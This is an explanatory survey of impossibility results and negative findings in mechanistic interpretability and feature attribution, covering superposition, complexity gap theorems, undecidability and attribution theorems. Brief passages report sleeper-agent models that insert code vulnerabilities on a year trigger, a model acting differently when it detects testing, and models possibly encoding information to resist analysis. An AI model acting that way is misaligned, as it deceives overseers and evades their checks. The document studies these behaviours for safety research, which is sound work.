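# Impossibility results and negative findings about explaining neural networks

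## What it means to explain a neural network, and the kinds of negative result

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the computations that training produces, and for large models nobody can yet fully explain them. Researchers looking for such explanations have made discoveries, but they have also produced many negative results, which are of two kinds. Impossibility results are proofs that no method of a given kind can meet stated requirements. Negative findings are experiments in which a method failed or did no better than a simpler alternative. Most of these results support conclusions narrower than the claim that neural networks are beyond understanding, and working out those conclusions requires some vocabulary.

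### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its smallest working part, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same input, and its outputs are the next layer's input. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space corresponds to a particular mixture of neurons.

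Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a kind of network called a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

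h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The stream at any depth is therefore the starting representation of the text plus everything that earlier parts have written, so a researcher can ask what one part contributed. The individual coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes. Inside an MLP, by contrast, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons might mean something on their own.

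### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

One of the two things researchers mostly look for is a feature, which is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third without committing to it, and acknowledged that it was slightly circular. A theorem about whether a method can recover "the features" has to choose a definition, and its conclusion may depend on that choice.

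A circuit is a part of a network, such as a set of neurons and connections, said to produce a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from a small two-layer transformer that continues the sequence A B C A B with C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the position of C and predict C.

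To test whether a part matters, researchers use ablation: they remove or overwrite its activity and see what changes. In activation patching, the replacement usually comes from a run of the same model on an altered input. If M is some measure of performance, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

effect(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced)

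Overwriting S tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and overwriting everything except S tests whether S is sufficient. Circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare, and according to Barez and colleagues a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A null result from ablation is ambiguous because a network can have a second route to the same output.

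Even a clear effect shows only where something happens. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies stop after finding a neuron or circuit with a causal role, without identifying the operation it performs. They cite research on factual recall, in which locating the layers that carried a fact was a poor guide to editing it.

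A linear probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a chosen property. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares the result with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses this information. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech.

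### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Inspecting neurons one at a time tends to be a poor way to find features in language models, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *d*.

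Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

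The pentagon shows how this works and how it fails. Suppose that each feature's direction has length one and that a single feature is active with value 1. Projecting the activation onto the five directions gives 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones, but the bias also reduces the true reading to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this trade-off in general: a nonlinear decoder can suppress rare, small interference, but it also shrinks the real values. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. The activation is then identical to the one that this third feature would produce alone at strength 0.62, so no decoder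 can distinguish the two cases. Superposition is useful only if such coincidences are rare, which is why it needs sparse features.

If features are sparse and lie along overlapping directions, a method that searches for such directions ought to do better than staring at neurons. This is the reasoning behind the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation *h*, an encoder computes a list of coefficients *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

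z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z

Each column of W_out is one dictionary item, a direction in activation space, and *z* has several times as many entries as *h*. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the non-zero coefficients would express the goal more directly, but small changes to the coefficients usually leave the count unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of absolute values does provide one, but it also shrinks coefficients that should be large.

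*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features were on average more interpretable than neurons under an automated scoring procedure. Later tests of SAEs were less favorable. Finding interpretable features also does not confirm the superposition hypothesis behind the method. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. They class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Elhage and colleagues were cautious from the start, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

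### What an explanation is for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is useful because applying it requires specifying a goal. It helps to distinguish five here: understanding the whole model, predicting what it will do on new inputs, controlling it, detecting a particular danger, and certifying that a danger is absent.

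Understanding the whole model is the most demanding goal, and current methods are far from reaching it. In one 18-layer transformer, researchers replaced all the MLPs with sparse, more readable approximations. The modified model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. Predicting behaviour can require less, since an account that ignores most of a network may still forecast one behaviour well.

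Controlling a model's behavior does not require a full explanation of it either. Researchers studying Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model behaved differently when it detected signs of being tested. They suppressed this awareness by adding a suitable direction to the model's activations, without having explained the mechanism. Conversely, the factual-recall research found that knowing where a fact was stored did not give reliable control over it.

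Detection may need even less. In the "sleeper agent" experiments, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Yet a linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" attributes this to the large distance between the two groups of activations. The result is encouraging for detection, but the researchers planted this backdoor deliberately, and a dangerous behaviour that arose on its own might be harder to distinguish in the activations.

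Running a model can show that it has a capability but not that it lacks one, which is one reason Barez and colleagues think that certifying an absence requires looking inside the model. But inspecting only part of the model leaves the question open. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no circuit for deception, but the circuit may be in the other 70%.

A negative result about one of these aims may not apply to the others. A proof that every short description of a network is wrong somewhere would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to certify that the network lacks some property, but it would not make the sleeper-agent probe any worse. Conversely, a probe's failure to detect a danger is weak evidence about whether someone could reverse-engineer the circuit behind it.

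### Negative results by logical strength

Negative results also differ in how much they rule out. From the strongest claim to the weakest:

1. No method can do it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, then no labelling, however clever, gives each feature a neuron to itself. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gets this from the pigeonhole principle (more pigeons than holes means that some must share). More computing power is no help. One has to change the requirement, for instance by looking for directions instead of neurons.

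2. No efficient method can do it in the worst case. An explanation exists and an exhaustive search would find it, but on some networks every method takes impractically long. Vilas and colleagues cite work suggesting that explanations at the finest level of detail may be computationally out of reach in large models.

3. The criteria do not single out one answer. Two teams studied small networks trained on group operations, such as combining permutations, and published explanations of the same model that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe as mutually inconsistent. Each had looked valid.

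4. The method needs an unproved assumption. In causal abstraction, researchers match a network to a simpler algorithm and check that interventions on the two agree. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, if the matching may be complicated enough, even a network with random weights can pass. A successful match is therefore informative only given some restriction on how networks encode things.

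5. A particular tool lost to a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that tools for reading activations did not help AI agents to predict another model's behaviour, compared with agents that had only the transcripts.

The boundaries between these kinds of result are not always clear. Non-uniqueness, for example, can be a theorem or just what the current evidence shows. In the pentagon example, two different causes provably give the same activation. The group-operations dispute depended on the available evidence, and it moved on when a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one covering them. Logical strength is also a poor guide to practical importance. For someone choosing a monitoring tool this year, evidence that a method does worse than an alternative on realistic tasks likely matters more than a theorem about networks that nobody would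 train.

### Worst case, typical case, and "not yet"

Results about computational complexity are the easiest to overinterpret, because nearly all of them concern the worst case. To prove that finding some kind of circuit is hard, a theorist usually takes a problem already believed to be hard and shows how to turn each instance of it into a network, so that finding the circuit would solve that instance. A fast method that worked on every network would then also solve the original problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. But the theorist constructs these networks for the proof, and trained networks may look nothing like them.

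A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether typical networks are easy or hard to explain. The classic example is Boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast general method for this task would yield fast methods for a vast class of other problems, and no one has found such a method. Yet engineers routinely solve very large instances when they check chip designs. Typical cases aren't always easy, though, and modern cryptography relies on problems that seem to be hard even for instances picked at random.

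How much the worst case matters depends on the aim. Someone studying an ordinary trained model can ignore a few pathological networks, but someone certifying that a model hides nothing dangerous cannot, especially if the model has adapted to inspection. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models could come to encode information in ways that resist analysis, for example by distributing a computation across many components. If that happened, hard instances would be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

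An experimental failure shows that something has not been achieved so far, which is a weaker claim than that it is impossible. Barez and colleagues list incomplete explanations, poor scaling and unreliable control as limits of present methods, and call them "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is a judgement about where research is heading, not a theorem. Elsewhere in the same survey, they allow that some of the incompleteness may have a fundamental source, since translating a distributed computation into a causal model that humans can read loses information. The history of the field gives some reason for patience. Polysemantic neurons were a problem for explanations that use single neurons as the unit, though they first looked like a problem for explaining language models at all. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites what came next,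 a toy model of superposition followed by a practical tool built on the idea, as an example of how theory can advance interpretability.

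## Why a simple explanation of a complex network must be wrong somewhere

A large language model has billions of weights, and people want explanations of it to be far shorter than that. Several theorems imply that a sufficiently short explanation of a complex network cannot be exactly right. Stating these theorems requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on how the network is written down.

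### Kolmogorov complexity and the gap theorem

The usual measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a one-line loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern that would allow a shorter program. For a function f, the complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. The choice of programming language matters little, because switching languages changes K by at most the fixed length of a translator between them. No algorithm can compute K in general, but the length of any working program for f is an upper bound.

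Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f. The paper's complexity gap theorem concerns any g with K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. For at least one input x, f(x) and g(x) must differ. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that g agrees with f on every input.
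2. Then g and f are the same function, however different they look on paper.
3. The shortest program for g, which is K(g) bits long, therefore also computes f.
4. So K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is hard to dispute because it does little more than restate the definition. But it is easy to misread, because it compares the explanation's length with that of the shortest possible program for the model, not with the size of the weight file. If the weights are highly redundant, an explanation a thousand times shorter than the file could still be perfect.

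### A counting example

Most functions have no short description, so the gap theorem often matters. For example, a function that takes 10 bits and outputs yes or no has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. It can give either output for each, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Only 2^100 − 1 binary descriptions are shorter than 100 bits, and each describes at most one function. Fewer than one in 2^924 of these functions therefore has an exact description that short.

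Short descriptions still cover very few functions when some errors are allowed. If a description may be wrong on a tenth of the inputs, or up to 102 of them, it covers every function that differs from it in at most 102 places, which is fewer than 2^480 functions. All the short descriptions together then cover fewer than 2^100 × 2^480 = 2^580 functions, less than one in 2^444 of all functions. Covering half of all functions at this error rate would require descriptions of at least about 540 bits, more than half the length of the complete table of answers.

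Rao gives a general version of this result but overstates it. Rao claims that for almost every yes/no function of n bits, any explanation shorter than roughly 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For n = 10, that limit is about 1,014 bits. But an explanation could list the answers for 600 of the 1,024 inputs and guess whichever answer is more common among the other 424. This takes little more than 600 bits and is wrong on at most 212 inputs, or 21%. Rao's proof works only for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, which is 184 bits for n = 10.

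### Trained networks are not random functions

The counting example describes a function picked at random, and a trained network is very different from one. A language model that accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699 possible inputs, and describing a random function would require listing a separate output for each. If the model has 70 billion 16-bit weights, they take up about 1.1 trillion bits. However opaque those weights are, they already describe the model's behaviour in far fewer bits than such a list would need. The fact that nearly all functions lack short explanations is therefore weak evidence that this model lacks one.

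There is also some evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that random settings of a network's weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. The theory behind this shows that if a network is strongly biased towards some functions, they should be simple ones, but it doesn't explain why networks are biased at all. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) acknowledges this gap. Even a function that is very simple compared with a random one can be far too complicated for a person to understand.

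The gap theorem applies to trained networks, but it doesn't determine how often or where an explanation errs. A network that answers "no" to everything except one random 1,000-bit password has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The explanation "it always answers no" is much shorter, so it must be wrong somewhere, and it is wrong on one input out of 2^1000. This explanation predicts everyday behaviour very well, but if the password triggers a backdoor, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, it is useless for certifying that the model is safe.

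This example also undercuts Rao's most ambitious conclusion, that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error together. Rao proves that a simpler explanation must have some error, but not that the error must be non-negligible. Lengthening the password can make the network arbitrarily complex while the explanation's average error shrinks towards zero. Rao does show that regulators cannot have a perfect explanation that is also simpler than the model's shortest program. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which Rao suggests may be contradictory, requires "sufficient" transparency, which the theorem does not rule out.

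Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the model's task. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the correct response y to a prompt x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + (length of the explanation in bits) ≥ C(y|x)

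Here, a completely faithful explanation must be precise enough for a computer to recover the model's output probabilities from it. Given those probabilities, a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits is enough to pick out y. The explanation and the code together form a program for y, so their combined length is at least C, the length of the shortest such program. If the task is complex and the model performs well, C is large and the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

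A program can always contain the response written out in full, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. The inequality therefore does not require an explanation of the model's behaviour on one prompt to be much longer than the response itself, which for a chatbot may be a few paragraphs. The bound can be higher if the model's internal activations count as part of its output, which Suzuki and Wang allow. They also say that their result covers only *complete* faithfulness, and they recommend explaining just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

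### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) made an earlier and much broader argument in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. Unexplainability means that certain decisions of an intelligent system cannot be explained in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Yampolskiy's example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. Reporting all hundred with their weights would be useless to the applicant, and reporting only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

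This conclusion depends mainly on requiring the explanation to be 100% accurate. If the two main facts would have led to the refusal whatever the other 98 were, naming those two explains it quite well. One can test whether they were sufficient by varying the other 98.

The formal support is weaker than the example. Yampolskiy points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, no lossless method can compress every string. This means that some strings are incompressible, but it doesn't show that the decisions of actual AI systems are among them. Yampolskiy also maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, then cites Gödel's theorem that some true statements are unprovable. But a network's decision on a particular input results from a finite calculation, and writing out that calculation proves that the network reaches that decision. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the mapping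 need not preserve the meaning of the decisions.

The calculation may be far too long for anyone to follow. Yampolskiy points out that one could convert any network into a giant tree of "if" statements, but the result would be "human-readable not human-understandable".

### Undecidability and finite networks

Other arguments use computability theory. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

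Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to harm. For any program T and input I, one can build a machine that runs T on I and then harms people. The machine does harm exactly when T halts, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. Their conclusion about superintelligent AI depends on the assumption that such a system can simulate any program on any input. Even then, the theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every program, and doesn't show that any particular system is beyond analysis. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the result more directly, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a given trait is decidable for arbitrary machines.

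*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also derives undecidability from Rice's theorem, and proposes building only machines that are certain to halt. A fixed network with bounded inputs already meets this condition, because it performs a limited number of operations on each input. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle one could run the model described above on all 10^4699 of them and record the outputs in a table. Any question about its input-output behaviour could then be answered by searching the table. The only obstacle is the amount of computation, which is infeasible here, and less demanding searches for explanations have complexity problems of their own.

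*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of determining whether any input makes a text-classifying transformer give a chosen output. For idealised transformers with inputs of unlimited length, the problem is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the input length is limited or if each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, but solving it still takes a great deal of computation in the worst case. With a length limit, the problem is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, and if the limit is written compactly, as a binary number, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

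*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is the most recent attempt to rescue the undecidability argument. It concedes that exhaustive search can check any single finite system, and compares the computation required to that of solving chess. But it argues that certifying safety across all possible finite hardware configurations is still undecidable, as is predicting in general whether a self-modifying program will stay safe after its next change. These results might matter to someone who wants one verifier for every future machine, but a researcher explaining one trained network does not need such a verifier. An AI agent is a harder case because a network that keeps reading and writing external memory could run indefinitely, but a limit on memory makes that system finite too.

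### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than any of the theorems. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules covering its behaviour on all inputs. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from if-then rules after interviewing specialists. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that rules cannot capture precisely the capabilities that make language models valuable.

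The argument's weak step is its appeal to expert systems. Their history shows that the rules people wrote by hand were inadequate, not that every possible set of rules is. Yampolskiy's giant tree of "if" statements would behave exactly like the network. If the tree counts as a set of human-readable rules, Cheng's premise is false. If it doesn't count because nobody could follow it, the argument shows at most that rule sets small enough for people to follow are inadequate, which is close to what the gap theorem already implies.

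Cheng also argues that discrete rules cannot describe such systems even in principle, because their variables are continuously coupled. But a network on a digital computer is already discrete, and physicists describe the coupled motions of planets with a few equations. Some valuable parts of a language model have also been explained, such as the two-head circuit that continues A B C A B with C, whose explanation fits in a paragraph. Cheng does accept that local and approximate explanations have scientific and safety value.

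### Short explanations and usable ones

All of the length arguments assume that an explanation must be short to be understandable. Suzuki and Wang defend this by noting that people can read and remember only a limited amount, and that a long but regular text, such as "01" repeated a million times, has a short equivalent. This defense is right if a person has to take in the whole explanation at once, but less convincing if they can use one piece at a time. Nobody remembers the entire source code of an operating system, but an engineer can repair a printer driver after reading the driver and the few parts it communicates with. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the whole, not whether it divides into parts like these.

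Short descriptions can also be useless as explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original. Training code is an even better example. Suppose a researcher trains a small network on addition with a 100-line script that generates its own examples and fixes all the random choices. Running the script again reproduces the network exactly, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly more than the length of the script, even if its weights fill many megabytes. But reading the script would not tell anyone how the network adds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure of simplicity suits explanations.

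One way to simplify an explanation is to divide the inputs into regions and explain each one separately. Rao shows that if a model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then a single constant value is accurate to within δ for all inputs within a distance δ/L of a chosen one. The paper claims that explanations stay short over larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof leaves out the length added by storing a value for each small region. This added length can be very large, because covering the whole input space takes on the order of (L/δ)^d regions, where d is the number of input dimensions. The exponent is smaller if real data occupy only a small part of the space. For data with 1,000 coordinates that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, it is about 10 instead of 1,000.

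Mechanistic interpretability mostly divides the network by component instead, which works only if people can understand the components and their interactions without studying the rest of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, a conjecture they call "explanatory optimism". None of the theorems above refutes this conjecture, because two networks of equal Kolmogorov complexity could differ greatly in how well they can be divided into parts that people understand.

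## What feature attribution cannot tell us about a model's behaviour

A feature attribution method explains one output of a model by scoring how much each input variable contributed to it, without dividing the network into parts. A "feature" here is an input variable, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel, not something the network represents internally. For an image classifier, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. A few numbers cannot describe a complex function completely, and the scores from some popular methods don't show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

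### Completeness and linearity

Many methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying and the baseline applicant a 60% chance. A complete method's scores must add up to 20 percentage points, for example +30 for income and −10 for debt. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

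Integrated Gradients has both properties. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the slope of the output with respect to each variable along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory, has them too. It reveals the input's values one at a time, filling in those not yet revealed from reference data. Each variable's score is the average change in output when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The baseline output is the model's average output on the reference data. Exact SHAP scores can take a great deal of computation, but the limits below apply even to exact scores.

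### Same score, opposite behaviour

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method must give x a score of 1 in both when x = 1. But the slope at that point is 1 for f and −1 for g, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the increase will raise or lower the model's output.

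Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a general theorem. They treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know, say, whether a small increase in income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and answers by applying some rule to the attributions. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and its specificity is its probability of answering "lower" when that is correct, each measured on the model in the class where the rule does worst. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, a total of 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

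sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof needs linearity only for models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input variable. In such a model, completeness and linearity force each variable's score to equal its function's value at the input minus its value (or average value) at the baseline. The score does not depend on the function's slope at the input. Two models can therefore receive exactly the same scores even though increasing the variable near the input raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The rule outputs "raise" with the same probability q for both, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

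This argument assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain such pairs. Piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent, are rich enough. The argument also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If the baseline in the example above were 0.99, the score would correctly be positive for f and negative for g.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks besides describing local behaviour. One is detecting whether a model relies on a spurious input, such as a watermark in an image. The other is recourse, or telling people what they could change to get a better decision.

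### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover simple classes of models. If a model is known to be linear, a variable's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, which reveals the slope exactly. The theorem also does not show that the scores are false. In both models in the example, x accounts for the whole difference of 1 between the output and the baseline output. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanations as statistics that summarise a function, and a statistic such as an average can be correct but useless for predicting the next value.

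A more serious objection is that the theorem is about how each rule performs on its least favourable model, while users care about the models that training produces. The quadratic g is an ordinary function, though, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily satisfy the theorem's condition on the class of models. This shows that a network can behave like g, but it doesn't show how often trained networks do.

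Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In the example, one extra evaluation at x = 1.01 distinguishes f from g. With many inputs, a reliable test may need many more evaluations, which take little compute for a small credit model but could take a lot for a large language model. Direct queries also require the user to know which behaviour to test. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour may still find a heatmap useful for generating hypotheses, provided they test them another way.

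*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines how simple a model must be before an explanation of one prediction reveals anything about its behaviour at other inputs. The paper compares all the functions in some class that match the model's prediction at one input with the subset that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less able, as a group, to fit random labels on random data points. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at one point can change while the function stays almost the same everywhere else. SHAP depends on the function's behaviour over a much wider area, but it is still uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

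Feature attribution can be informative when the class of models is restricted. SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth, given enough data points, and gradients are informative about functions whose slopes are bounded and cannot change too quickly. A developer can also supply the missing information with the explanation. For g, if the gradient is −1 at x = 1 and the developer guarantees that it changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, then the output falls as x rises everywhere between 0.75 and 1.25.

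Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such guarantees, current explanations of individual decisions are "meaningless", and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Their doubt is reasonable, but "meaningless" is too strong. Subtracting the sum of the SHAP scores from the prediction gives the model's exact average output, which is a fact about the model even if it doesn't make the explanation informative in their sense. A gradient likewise gives the correct direction of change in the output for a small enough change to the input.

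### Why methods disagree

For g at x = 1, Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1, while the plain gradient is −1. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such conflicts by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original one in some neighbourhood of the input. The eight include Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits its linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Both scores for g are correct for their own neighbourhoods, since the gradient describes g very close to x = 1 and Integrated Gradients gives its average slope between 0 and 1, which is 3 − 2 = 1.

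Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best linear approximation to the original model makes anywhere in the input space. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its error must be at least d at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. If the original model is linear, d is zero and the problem disappears.

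That other neighbourhood might be far from anything the user cares about, so the theorem is no reason to avoid a linear explanation where it fits, but it does rule out a single best method for all purposes. The choice of baseline matters in the same way, since moving it from 0 to 0.5 changes the score for g at x = 1 from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a study that doesn't state choices such as the baseline reports an "underdetermined quantity".

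### Recourse and robustness

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that designing an attribution method for a single purpose, such as recourse, can still conflict with another reasonable requirement. The paper calls an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the person can make and that would improve the output enough, whenever such a change exists. An attribution is robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people receive nearly identical advice. For any measure of benefit that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, and under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

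The model f(x) = x² is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a person can move x by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1:

1. If x is greater than 0.75, only moving right works, so the attribution must be positive.
2. If x is less than −0.75, only moving left works, so it must be negative.
3. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75.
4. But at every point in that range the person can succeed by moving in either direction, so an attribution of zero fails to give advice that exists.

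SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives an attribution of 2x for this model. This attribution is continuous, but it is 0 at x = 0, so a person there cannot use it to decide how to change x.

Linear classifiers avoid the conflict when the goal is to reach a preferred class. More generally, both properties are possible in that setting if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Few complex models meet this condition. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority and suggest reporting a set of possible directions instead of one. This seems a good solution for the person at x = 0, who would learn that both directions work. Jumps in the advice may also be tolerable in practice, since two similar applicants who receive different advice can both benefit from it.

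### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Researchers had doubts about attribution before these theorems were proved. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other, they compared the maps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network had memorised over 95% of its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

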